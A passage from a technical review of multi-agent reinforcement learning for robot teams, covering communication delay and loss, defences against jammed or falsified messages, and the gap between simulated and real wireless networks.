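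The comparison with other delay-aware methods is weaker. Gao and colleagues ran DACOM without TimeNet, the part that decides how long to wait, because their delays lasted whole steps. They also wrote their own version of CoDe. At an average delay of three steps, it won 29% of battles on 1o_2r_vs_4r and 24% on 1o_10b_vs_1r, far below the 69% and 62% that Song and colleagues reported for the original under varying delays with the same average. CDCMA won 69% and 84%. The two experiments differ in training and in the spread of delays, but on these figures CDCMA clearly beats the original CoDe only on 1o_10b_vs_1r.

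Requests in CDCMA also use no airtime and arrive instantly. On a real link they would take airtime and add a further delay, which could be as long as the message's own.

### Does robustness carry over?

A team rarely trains on exactly the channel it will use. In navigation, CDCMA agents trained on the shortest delays scored −1.93 when tested on the longest, almost as well as agents trained on the longest (−1.89). Fewer than 1% of the delays in the first group's training lasted four steps or more. Sending a forecast of several steps probably helps, since the same message can be useful after one step or after four. CoDe's agents were also robust to delays in StarCraft, although they had trained without any.

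Training with random message loss helps agents cope with lost messages, but training on the kind of loss they will face helps more. In a task where agents spread out over landmarks, CC-MADDPG scored −127.6 under medium distance-based loss after training with 20% random dropout, and −98.0 after training on distance-based loss. In Simple Reference, matching the training loss to the test raised the score from 73.8 to 107.5, well above the 76.9 that the dropout-trained agents scored over a perfect channel. One possible reason is that when loss depends on distance, an agent that stops hearing a teammate can infer that the teammate is far away, but only if it has trained on a channel where that is true.

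Hu and colleagues report that Herald also copes with bursts of losses and with loss rates it did not train on. It does not reduce performance when the channel is perfect, because it then passes every message on unchanged. Dropout can reduce performance on a perfect channel; in Simple Reference, raising the dropout rate from 20% to 80% lowered the score from 54.4 to 38.0. On a further StarCraft map without delays, CDCMA won 89% of battles, compared with 84% for TGCNet. CDCMA had trained for that test without delays and with its forecasts switched off, so the result does not show how much performance a team prepared for long delays would lose on a fast link.

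Few of these tests combine loss and delay. CDCMA's channel delivers every message eventually, and Herald's delivers messages on time or not at all. On Wi-Fi, where a radio resends a packet several times before giving up, agents would face both faults on the same link.

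## False messages and jamming

An opponent can choose which messages to damage and can wait for the rare moment when one error does the most harm, whereas nobody chooses which messages a noisy or crowded channel damages.

Suppose a robot receives one of 16 possible messages at each of 20 steps, and one of the 20 messages arrives wrong. At one step, the robot is at a gap while a teammate is inside it. If the robot then receives "the gap is clear", the two collide and the team loses 100 points. Any other wrong message causes a delay, and the team loses 1 point. If the channel picks the step and the wrong message at random, a collision happens on average once in $20 \times 15 = 300$ runs, and the average loss is 1.33 points. An opponent who also changes only one message, but chooses the step and the replacement, can cause the collision in every run, so the team loses 100 points each time.

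Suppose the robot can prevent the collision by stopping to look before it enters, which loses it 1 point per run. Under random errors, looking saves only 0.33 points per run, so training with noise teaches the robot not to look. Against the opponent, looking saves 100 points.

Attackers that learn to mislead a trained team can harm it much more than random noise or random messages do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, trained agents with random noise on their messages in a three-corridor version of Hallway, where agents must arrive together. The agents always succeeded under random noise but only 13% of the time against attackers trained to mislead them. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, found that an attacker hardly affected a team of CommNet predators early on,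 when its messages were random. Once the attacker had learned what to send, it cut the team's return by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in the other.

### Blocked messages and false ones

An attacker can jam messages or replace them with false ones. A receiver that notices a message is missing can act without it. If the team has learned to act well without messages, jamming can remove roughly the benefit that communication added. False messages can do more damage. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that undefended agents under strong attack sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated.

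Jamming can have the same effect as a false message when agents treat the absence of a message as information. Under temporal message control, for example, if an update is blocked, the receiver acts as if nothing has changed.

A jammer does more harm than random loss because it can pick the most important links. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) presents DMAC, a method that trains an adversary to find and block these links, then retrains the team against it. The retrained team spreads its messages more evenly over the links. Its win rate fell less under attack and was the highest of the methods compared under normal conditions. This approach conflicts with saving bandwidth by sending only a few valuable messages, because a jammer then has fewer messages to block.

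### What authentication solves

Ordinary message authentication adds a short tag to each message, computed from its contents and a secret key. The receiver checks the tag and discards the message if it does not match. An attacker without the key can't change or invent a message unnoticed, and a sequence number covered by the tag lets the receiver detect an old message that an attacker resends. Forged messages are discarded, so their effect on the agents is the same as message loss, which the methods in the previous section can handle. A 16-byte tag would add about 12 microseconds to a one-number broadcast on 802.11b, which takes 265 microseconds without it. The robots should not all share one key, because any of them could then pose as another.

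Authentication does not stop jamming or show that a message is true. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who has taken over an agent can change its messages before the agent sends them. A teammate with a broken sensor also sends false reports with valid authentication tags.

Unlike a faulty agent, a hostile one may adapt its messages to whatever its teammates check. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to give each message a confidence weight. They consider four kinds of bad sender, from faulty ones to omniscient ones that know how the other agents communicate and detect lies. The filter assumes that the number of bad senders is known, but not which agents they are. If there are more than assumed, it will probably give their messages too much weight.

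Liu and colleagues also describe a system that combines reputations with what they call message authentication. Unlike a cryptographic tag, this authentication tests whether a message is plausible by comparing the received data with an agent's own experience.

### Weighing each message

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, build a plausibility check into the choice of action. In their method, ADMAC, an agent acts in four steps:

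1. From its own observations and memory, it gives each possible action a base preference.
2. From each message $m_j$ and its current observation, it computes a further set of preferences.
3. A separate network, the reliability estimator, compares the message with the agent's observation and memory and gives it a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. The agent adds everything up and turns the totals into probabilities:

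$$v = v_{\text{base}} + \sum_j w_j\, v_{\text{message}}(o, m_j), \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{e^{v[a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{v[a']}}.$$

Suppose a robot at the gap has no initial preference between "go" and "wait". A true message adds −2 to the score for "go" and +2 to the score for "wait", and a false one adds +3 and −3. If both messages get full weight, the totals are +1 and −1, and the robot goes with probability 0.88. If the estimator gives the false message a weight of 0.1, the totals are −1.7 and +1.7, and the probability falls to 0.03.

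Yu and colleagues first train the team without attacks. They then replace some messages with random or deliberately misleading ones and label every message by its effect. A message counts as reliable if it gives above-average support to the action the agent would most likely have chosen without tampering. The estimator learns to predict these labels, so it can accept a false message that happens to be harmless.

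The three test tasks, each with five agents, were collecting food, hunting prey and finding treasure. Attackers changed each message with a given probability, either by adding noise or by searching for the message that would most reduce support for the best action. ADMAC had the best overall performance, and in the hunting task it beat undefended TarMAC agents on a clean channel. Ordinary adversarial training, in which agents face attacks while they learn, helped against strong attacks but slightly reduced clean performance. A perfect estimator, possible only in simulation, would have protected the agents better. The attacks optimised one message at a time, so the tests do not show how well ADMAC would withstand attacks planned over a whole episode.

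ADMAC depends on the receiver already knowing something relevant to the message. For example, an agent that has already searched a square can reject a report that the target is there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence weakens when messages contain information the receiver cannot get any other way, which is also when communication is most useful.

### Detecting and rebuilding messages

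Xue and colleagues try to recover the original message. One network, the detector, estimates whether each message is malicious, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the suspicious ones before they reach the agents. Both train in simulation, where the training algorithm has access to the original messages and the attacker's changes. The reconstructor also trains to leave genuine messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does less harm.

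The attacker controls one agent's messages but not its actions, so teammates cannot identify the compromised agent from its behaviour. At an easy road junction with up to five cars, the attack lowered TarMAC's success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. At a hard junction with up to 20 cars, the attack lowered the rate from 94.9% to 88.8%, and it was 93.2% with the filter, but the results under attack with and without the filter varied too much between runs to be clearly different.

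Rebuilding a message can work only if the altered version still contains some trace of the original. Xue and colleagues trained their attacker with a penalty for large changes, which encouraged it to leave such a trace. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker may replace the whole message, in which case the original information is lost.

The filter also failed against an attacker that adapted to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the CommNet team's return fell by about 30% in one version of the predator task and 20% in the other. Their full method, R-MACRL, therefore treats attack and defence as a game. Each side repeatedly trains a new policy against the best mixture of the other side's existing policies, then adds the new policy to its own collection. R-MACRL improved the defended team's expected return by 2–11% over a single filter.

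Neither the filter nor R-MACRL needs an honest majority. In StarCraft teams of four with two malicious members, the filter still restored cooperation, though it took much longer to train.

### Training against many attackers

Yuan and colleagues change the team's policy instead of its messages. Their method, MA3C, alternates between training the team and training a population of 20 attackers. Each attacker can alter every message in the team, but only by a limited amount. To keep the population varied, MA3C compares how the team behaves under each attack. A new attacker that produces sufficiently different behaviour replaces the oldest one in the population. Otherwise, MA3C compares it with the most similar existing attacker and keeps the stronger of the two.

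The table shows success rates in the three-corridor Hallway and on a StarCraft map where a scout has to guide two fighters to the enemy. "One attacker" means a single attacker that keeps learning, with its earlier versions kept for training.

| Training | Hallway: clean | Hallway: noise | Hallway: attack | StarCraft: clean | StarCraft: noise | StarCraft: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 53% | 0% | 81% | 73% | 26% |
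| Random noise | 99% | 100% | 13% | 88% | 82% | 51% |
| One attacker | 67% | 67% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 28% |
| MA3C, variety not enforced | 66% | 68% | 96% | 86% | 73% | 54% |
| MA3C | 97% | 79% | 98% | 86% | 87% | 67% |

MA3C did best under attack in both tasks and lost little or nothing on a clean channel. But in Hallway it performed worse under random noise than under attack, and worse than the team trained on noise. Sun and colleagues note that accidental faults are no worse than attacks. That is true of the worst possible attack, but a team trained against particular attackers may still be unprepared for messages those attackers never sent.

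The test attackers were new to the team, but Yuan and colleagues produced them with MA3C's own method, which may favour MA3C. When attackers could make larger changes than in training, every method did worse, though MA3C kept its lead on the StarCraft map. Training is also slow, taking just over five days in one task, compared with nine hours for the same team without a defence.

### Guaranteed behaviour

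Unlike these defences, the ablated message ensemble (AME) of Sun and colleagues comes with a guarantee. It holds as long as an attacker changes fewer than half of the messages an agent receives from its teammates, even if the attacker can change them in any way. AME trains the agent to act on $k$ messages picked at random. In use, the agent applies this policy to every possible set of $k$ messages and takes the action chosen most often. If actions are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median.

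With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. Two false messages affect 13 pairs and leave 15 clean. If an action gets at least 14 votes, at least one clean pair must have voted for it. An agent can check the vote count at every step, so it knows when this guarantee no longer holds. For continuous actions, the median lies within the range of actions that the clean pairs suggest, because those pairs are a majority. With three false messages, only ten of the 28 pairs are clean, and the agent would have to use single messages instead of pairs to keep this guarantee.

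Sun and colleagues tested AME with nine agents collecting food and with ten managing stocks of goods. With one or two false senders, which the guarantee covers, rewards stayed close to those without an attack. With three, agents using AME still did better than undefended agents. Adversarial training gave no benefit here, perhaps because these attackers could change messages without limit.

The guarantee holds only if most of the messages an agent receives are honest, so without authentication, one attacker could outvote the team by sending messages under several names. Small teams get little protection even with authentication. An agent with two teammates has no guarantee if either one lies, because half of the messages it receives are then false.

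Voting also discards information that only one agent has. Yuan and colleagues tested AME on three agents that must gather at a piece of gold only one can see at first. Even without an attack, agents using AME succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 88% for undefended agents. With only some channels under attack, agents using AME succeeded 17% of the time and those using MA3C 86%.

The five robots would have the same problem. Each receives four messages, so AME can guarantee protection against one liar, and for continuous actions it must use one message at a time. Suppose one teammate reports that it is in the gap and three report that they are elsewhere. If any one of those three reports, heard alone, would lead a robot to go, "go" wins by three votes to one. The robots then collide, even though all four messages are true. The guarantee still holds because a clean message supported the action.

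CroMAC, another certified method that Liu and colleagues describe, assumes instead that an attacker can change each number in the messages by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. It calculates the range of scores that the agent's network could give each action under such changes. If the best action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest, no permitted change can alter the choice. This method lets a single agent's warning affect the decision, and it suits small sensor errors. It offers no guarantee against a hijacked teammate that replaces "I am in the gap" with "the gap is clear", unless the two messages differ by no more than $\epsilon$ in each number.

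## From simulation to working robots

Most results so far come from simulators, where researchers added one or two faults to an otherwise perfect channel. A real radio link can produce all the faults at once and also disturbs the timing of the robots' decisions. A policy that copes with each fault separately in simulation may therefore fail on physical robots.

### What simulators leave out

In a typical simulator, all agents observe, exchange messages and act together before the clock advances. *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Gielis, Shankar and Prorok, 2022) explains why real robot networks rarely work like this. Six differences between simulators and real networks change what a policy receives.

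- Separate clocks. Simulated messages all describe the same instant. If real robots each run their policy every 100 milliseconds on their own clocks, a message that arrives instantly can still be almost 100 milliseconds old when the receiver uses it. A robot may also combine one teammate's new report with another's old one, which never happens in training.
- Contention. Wi-Fi sets no upper limit on how long a message may wait for the channel. Waits get longer when many robots are close together, which is also when they most need to hear from each other.
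- Retransmission. A resent packet arrives late, and so do the packets queued behind it.
- Packet headers. Because of their fixed overhead, frequent short messages can fill the channel, and some then arrive late or not at all.
- Changing range. Many simulators connect any two robots within a fixed distance. Walls, other signals and the robots' own speed change the real range, so messages from a nearby teammate may suddenly stop.
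- Other traffic. Position data, video and other people's devices use the same channel, so delays can change for reasons the agent cannot observe.

Real robots also finish their actions at different times. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) points out that the same actions from the same starting point can therefore lead to different situations, depending on which robot finishes first.

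### Five robots at a narrow gap

Blumenkamp and colleagues measured the combined effect of these differences on the five robots from the first section. They trained the policy in a simulator with synchronised messages, then moved it onto real robots in stages. For each condition, they ran 16 sets of start and goal positions 12 times each, for a total of 192 episodes. An episode succeeded if every robot reached its goal without touching the wall or coming within 0.32 metres of another robot.

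| Where the policy ran | Success | Median time of successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Real robots, one central policy | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Real robots, five separate policies on one computer | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
| On board, messages through a router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| On board, direct radio links | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

Under central control, a single program calculates all five actions at once, so messages between robots cannot be late. The 5.7-percentage-point drop from simulation therefore comes from physical effects the simulator left out, such as how quickly the robots respond to commands.

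Next, five copies of the policy ran on the same computer without waiting for one another. Their messages hardly used a network, so this step isolates the effect of separate clocks. The success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, or eight episodes out of 192, which could be due to chance.

The largest drop, 26.5 points, came when the policies moved onto the robots and their messages went through a Wi-Fi router. Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute it to wireless delays and contention, but the policies also now ran on small Raspberry Pi computers, and each robot now received its own position from a motion-capture system over the same Wi-Fi network. Some of the collisions may therefore have come from late information about a robot's own position instead of late messages from teammates.

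Giving the robots separate radios for direct messages raised success by 10.9 points, which suggests that contention at the router caused part of the drop. Success was still 19.8 points below central control. (The paper's closing text gives the difference as 22 points, but its table gives 19.8.)

When Blumenkamp and colleagues added communication delays to the simulator, success fell sharply, while travel time changed much less. Delay increased collisions more than travel time. Most of the increase in travel time had already appeared under central control, before the robots exchanged any messages by radio.

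They also varied the range within which robots use each other's messages, which was 2 metres in training. Success over direct links was 70.3% with the 2-metre limit, 66.7% with no limit and 62.5% with a randomly varying limit. Both differences from 70.3% could be due to chance. Receiving messages from more teammates did not clearly help, perhaps because the policy had not trained with so many neighbours at the gap.

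At their top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robots cover 7.5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, the longest acceptable delay. Two robots driving straight at each other get 15 centimetres closer in that time, nearly half the collision threshold. With a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, each robot takes 1.5 seconds and 1.13 metres to stop from top speed, so the two need about 2.25 metres between them, which is more than the 2-metre range of their messages. Robots converging on a gap usually approach each other more slowly, but they still have little time to make up for a missed message.

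### Why fewer retries helped

Blumenkamp and colleagues tested the network separately with five Raspberry Pis placed 2 to 10 metres apart. At default settings and 200 messages per second, only 44% of messages arrived.

By default, the messaging software sends a separate copy of each message to every receiver. When five robots each have one report to share, they send 20 packets instead of five, and ten robots would send 90 instead of ten. If two packets collide, both senders try again, up to seven times, which can cause more collisions. Even at 20 messages per second, some delays were longer than the time between decisions.

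Broadcasting removes the extra copies, and Wi-Fi hardware doesn't resend broadcasts. For packets that still go to a single receiver, a lower retry limit keeps the radio from repeatedly resending an old message while a newer one waits. The best settings combined broadcasting, a limit of one retry, and the messaging software's own reports of missing messages. With these settings, about 84% of messages arrived within 20 milliseconds, and the rest never arrived. These settings suit robots that report their positions many times per second.

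Tuning accounts for only part of the improvement from 44% to 84%, because the tuned settings were tested at a lighter load, which causes fewer collisions even without tuning. That load was about 60 messages per second, roughly the load during an episode.

If losses are independent, 84% delivery means that a robot hears from all four teammates in only about half of the rounds. The policy adds up the messages it receives, so losing a teammate's message has the same effect as that teammate being out of range. In training, messages were missing only when the teammate was more than 2 metres away. A robot that misses a message at the gap may therefore act as if the way were clear.

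### A team that kept succeeding

Sebastián, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Multi-Robot Problems*, report a much better result. Their policy treats each robot as a physical system that stores energy, loses it, and exchanges it with its neighbours. Attention networks learn how large the storage, loss and exchange terms should be. The researchers trained the policy in simulation with four robots and perfect communication. Without further training, it controlled teams of 4, 8, 12 and 16 robots in the Robotarium, a robot laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. Each robot had to reach its own destination without a collision.

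Sebastián and colleagues imposed three faults on the communication. Each link had a 10% chance of disappearing, each message had a 10% chance of picking up Gaussian noise, and each message had a 10% chance of arriving between 33 and 330 milliseconds late. The success rate was 100% for every team size.

The task left more room for error than the narrow gap. Sixteen robots crowded the arena, but they did not all have to pass through one opening. Robots with separate destinations may also need few messages. In example runs from *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, simulated agents reached their goals without collisions even though they could not communicate for 75% of the episode.

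The delays were longer than the 50 milliseconds that mattered at the gap, but they affected only one message in ten. Robotarium robots also move at only about 0.2 metres per second, so they cover less than 7 centimetres during the longest imposed delay. In the model that Sebastián and colleagues use for these robots, a command sets the speed directly, so a robot can stop almost at once when a correct message arrives, whereas the robots at the gap may need more than a metre to stop.

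The channel was also easier in ways that the fault rates do not reflect. The chance of a fault did not depend on the number of robots, whereas on a shared radio channel 16 robots would cause more contention than four. Each decision also requires three rounds of messages, in which robots exchange first their states, then some of the learned terms, and finally a combined energy term. Sebastián and colleagues assumed negligible delay between rounds. If 84% of messages arrived in each round, as in the tuned network at the gap, only 59% of three-round exchanges with a given neighbour would be complete.

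The researchers ran each team size only three times. At the gap, the robots succeeded 86% of the time before they used radio messages. Even at that rate, twelve successes in a row would happen about one time in six, so the two experiments are compatible. Slow robots with room to correct mistakes can tolerate moderate faults. Nobody has tested whether the physics-informed policy would also do better at the gap.

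### Training for the real network

The most common remedy is to vary the channel randomly during training, so that the real channel resembles one the policy was trained on. *CALF* (Purves and Liò, 2026) measured how much this helps when a single agent controls a system over a network. In CartPole, one of its tasks, the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. The simulated cart ran on a Raspberry Pi and the policy on a desktop computer. The degraded Wi-Fi in the table is a real link with added faults that give it an average delay of 80 milliseconds and 10% loss.

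| Training | Simulator, no delay | Ethernet cable | Ordinary Wi-Fi | Degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 288 | 173 | 92 |
| Fixed delay of 50 ms | 482 | 425 | 348 | 218 |
| Random delay and loss | 476 | 458 | 442 | 378 |

Training with random delay and loss lowered the policy's score by about 4% without a network but raised it fourfold on degraded Wi-Fi. In a second task, where the agent had to find a key and open a door, the success rate on degraded Wi-Fi rose from 44% to 74%.

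The Ethernet column suggests that the radio was only part of the problem. The cable had a delay of about 2 milliseconds and lost no packets, yet the score of the policy trained without delay fell from 495 to 288. Running the cart and the policy on separate machines may itself have disturbed the timing of their exchanges.

Purves and Liò conclude that varying delays and losses do more harm than a constant delay. In a separate test on degraded Wi-Fi, policies scored 275 after training with a fixed 50-millisecond delay, 315 with only random delays, and 308 with only losses. But the table gives 218 for what appears to be the same fixed-delay training, and that discrepancy is larger than the differences that support the conclusion. The advantage of training with all the faults together is much clearer.

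Those tests involved one agent and no learned messages. In *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on two real robots that explore a set of rooms and share learned summaries of what they have seen. In their method, ACE, each robot chooses its next destination as soon as it reaches the previous one, without waiting for its partner. During training, each robot pauses for a random three to five simulator steps before each choice.

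The two robots explored the whole area in 25.6 seconds on average, compared with 28.5 seconds for robots trained to act in step. The experiment does not separate the effect of the random pauses from that of training without a common clock. Messages made exploration faster in simulation on a larger map, where two agents needed 74 seconds with ACE and 159 seconds without communication.

Too much variation in training can worsen performance. In a simulated test where one of four agents dropped out halfway, exploration took 48.9 seconds after training with pauses of three to five steps and 60.2 seconds after training with pauses of one to ten. Prorok, Blumenkamp and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* that randomisation can make a task needlessly hard and so lead to worse policies. Designers should therefore measure the real network before they choose the range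 of faults for training. The network model can be simple, since Agarwal and colleagues' QNet transferred to real Wi-Fi after training on a single randomised queue.

### Simulating the network in detail

A more detailed approach connects a robot simulator to a network simulator. *ROS-NetSim* (2021) does this for robots that run the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for linking robot programs:

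1. The robot simulator moves the robots and describes the path between each pair, including any obstacles.
2. The robots' own programs generate network traffic, which ROS-NetSim captures.
3. A network simulator such as ns-3 calculates what happens to the traffic under these conditions.

The programs are therefore subject to contention and delays that depend on where the robots are and how much they send, which a fixed loss rate cannot reproduce. The two simulators are hard to keep in step because a robot simulator advances in regular time steps while a network simulator jumps from one event to the next. *A Reliable and Low Latency Synchronizing Middleware for Co-simulation* (2022) and *SynchroSim* (2022) present other ways to combine them, also using ns-3, which represents individual packets and their headers.

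Prorok and colleagues describe realistic network simulation as helpful but resource-intensive. Its accuracy also depends on how well the designer knows the building and the other devices in it. Using the detailed simulator only for a final check takes fewer resources. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* describes policies that were trained in a simulator with synchronised actions, then tested before deployment in a second simulator with the real robots' uneven timing.

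### Training on the robots themselves

Training on hardware removes the need to model the channel, but it is slow. Purves and Liò's system completed about 100,000 steps per hour without a network, 50,000 with simulated faults, and 20,000 over a real network. ACE needed 50 million steps of training in its simplest simulator. At 20,000 steps per hour, that would take more than three months, and real robots would collide during training. The policy would also be trained on only one building's network.

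Some methods combine hardware with simulation. Prorok and colleagues suggest training real robots in mixed reality, where part of the surroundings is simulated. Purves and Liò's software can record delays on a real network and replay them in a simulator. A recording includes irregular delays that a simple formula would miss. However, as in QNet's cellular tests, the replayed delays do not change with the agents' own traffic.

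Engineers can also make real robots behave more like simulated ones. In *IDEA* (2026), each robot sends a "ready" signal to a coordinating robot, which broadcasts an "execute" signal once it has received all of them. All the robots then act together, as they did in training. But the others have to wait for the slowest robot, and a lost signal can delay the whole team. With five robots and 84% delivery, all eight signals (four "ready" and four copies of "execute") would arrive only a quarter of the time, so the robots need to repeat them until they arrive.

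For a team that must react within a fraction of a second, the best-supported approach is to measure the real network, train with random faults within the measured range, and then test on the robots. A detailed network simulator is most useful when the team is too large to test in full or when its own traffic causes most of the delay.

### What recent robot trials send

Several recent trials used physical robots without testing whether learned messages still work over a real network. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports flights in which small drones carried a load together, with average position errors below 5.8 centimetres. A central computer estimated the drones' positions and gave each policy only its local view, so the flights mainly tested control. The researchers tested missing messages separately. *Learning Multi-Agent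 Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) counts delays among the differences between simulation and real robots, and tests how well the policy withstands them.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) studies teams of 20 to 100 robots that lose 20–60% of their messages, but only in simulation. It trains a separate policy for each combination of team size and loss rate, so a warehouse whose network changes during the day might need several. A safety mechanism can correct what the policy proposes, so the robots do not always follow it.

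The most informative recent test is *EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained robots mainly on recordings of people working together, along with robot demonstrations, instead of on reward. Three robots sorted laundry, loaded a box onto a cart, or handled a bundle of wires. Each robot broadcast a learned vector and also used designed fields that described its distance and position relative to its teammates, any object they shared, and the age and quality of the information. It calculated these fields from its own sensors and its teammates' messages. Each success rate below comes from 90 trials.

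| Team | Average success |
|---|---|
| No communication | 42.2% |
| Messages of the same size, without designed fields or quality weighting | 50.0% |
| Full system | 72.2% |
| Full system without designed fields | 38.9% |
| Full system without quality weighting | 45.6% |
| Full system with 30% loss and 100 ms of extra delay | 66.7% |

Messages without the designed fields raised success by only 7.8 points over no communication, which could be chance. They appeared to make the wire task harder, as success there fell from 36.7% to 30.0%. Removing the designed fields from the full system lowered success by 33.3 points. The fields also contain information from the robot's own sensors, so this drop does not measure the value of the designed messages alone.

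Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their full system with message loss and delay, and it lost little performance when they added these faults in testing. Its quality weighting gives less influence to old or uncertain information and to messages from poor links. Replacing this weighting with a simple choice between valid and invalid information lowered success by 26.6 points, even without added loss or delay.

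### Why engineers may prefer designed messages

Learned messages have worked on physical robots, but the trials described here involved small teams in controlled settings. Gielis and colleagues report that central control by radio has become increasingly popular for tasks that need guaranteed performance, such as warehouse retrieval and parcel delivery. In those systems, the robots follow instructions whose meaning engineers have fixed in advance.

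One reason to prefer designed messages over learned ones is that they are easier to certify. Suppose a coordinator sends a robot the message "you may use the gap until 14:02:05", and grants the gap to only one robot at a time. If the robots' clocks agree closely enough and every robot leaves before its time expires, an engineer can prove that no two robots will be in the gap together. This holds even if a message is lost, because a robot that receives no permission waits. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses similar rules that specify what robots can send, when they create each type of message, and how long a robot's claim to a task stays valid.

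With a learned code, engineers would have to rely mainly on testing or on guarantees that cover only limited changes to a message. After $N$ test runs without a collision, they can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about $3/N$. To show that fewer than one passage in 100,000 ends in a collision, they would need about 300,000 collision-free runs. They might also have to repeat the tests each time they retrain the policy.

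Designed messages also make faults easier to trace. After a collision, a log might show that a robot received "the gap is clear" two seconds late. A log of learned vectors would show the delay too, but not how the robot interpreted the message. Blumenkamp and colleagues needed hundreds of episodes with different arrangements of computers and radios to work out which part of their system caused the failures.

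Robots from different makers also need a shared format for their messages. Gielis and colleagues found no wireless data standard designed specifically for communication between autonomous robots, although a working group had begun to develop one. Separately trained agents may not share a learned code, so updating one robot could require updating the whole fleet.

Designing good messages by hand takes effort, and Prorok and colleagues note that hand-designed coordination often performs worse than engineers hope. Learned messages help most when robots observe more than they can send. On ACE's smaller maps, for example, a robot's view is 1,575 numbers, which the network reduces to 100.

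At the narrow gap, each robot's observation contains six numbers, two each for its position, the direction and distance to its goal, and its predicted position. A hand-designed message could carry all six in 24 bytes, less than a typical Wi-Fi address header, so a learned code could save almost no radio time. The robots could still use reinforcement learning to decide how to respond to the hand-designed messages.
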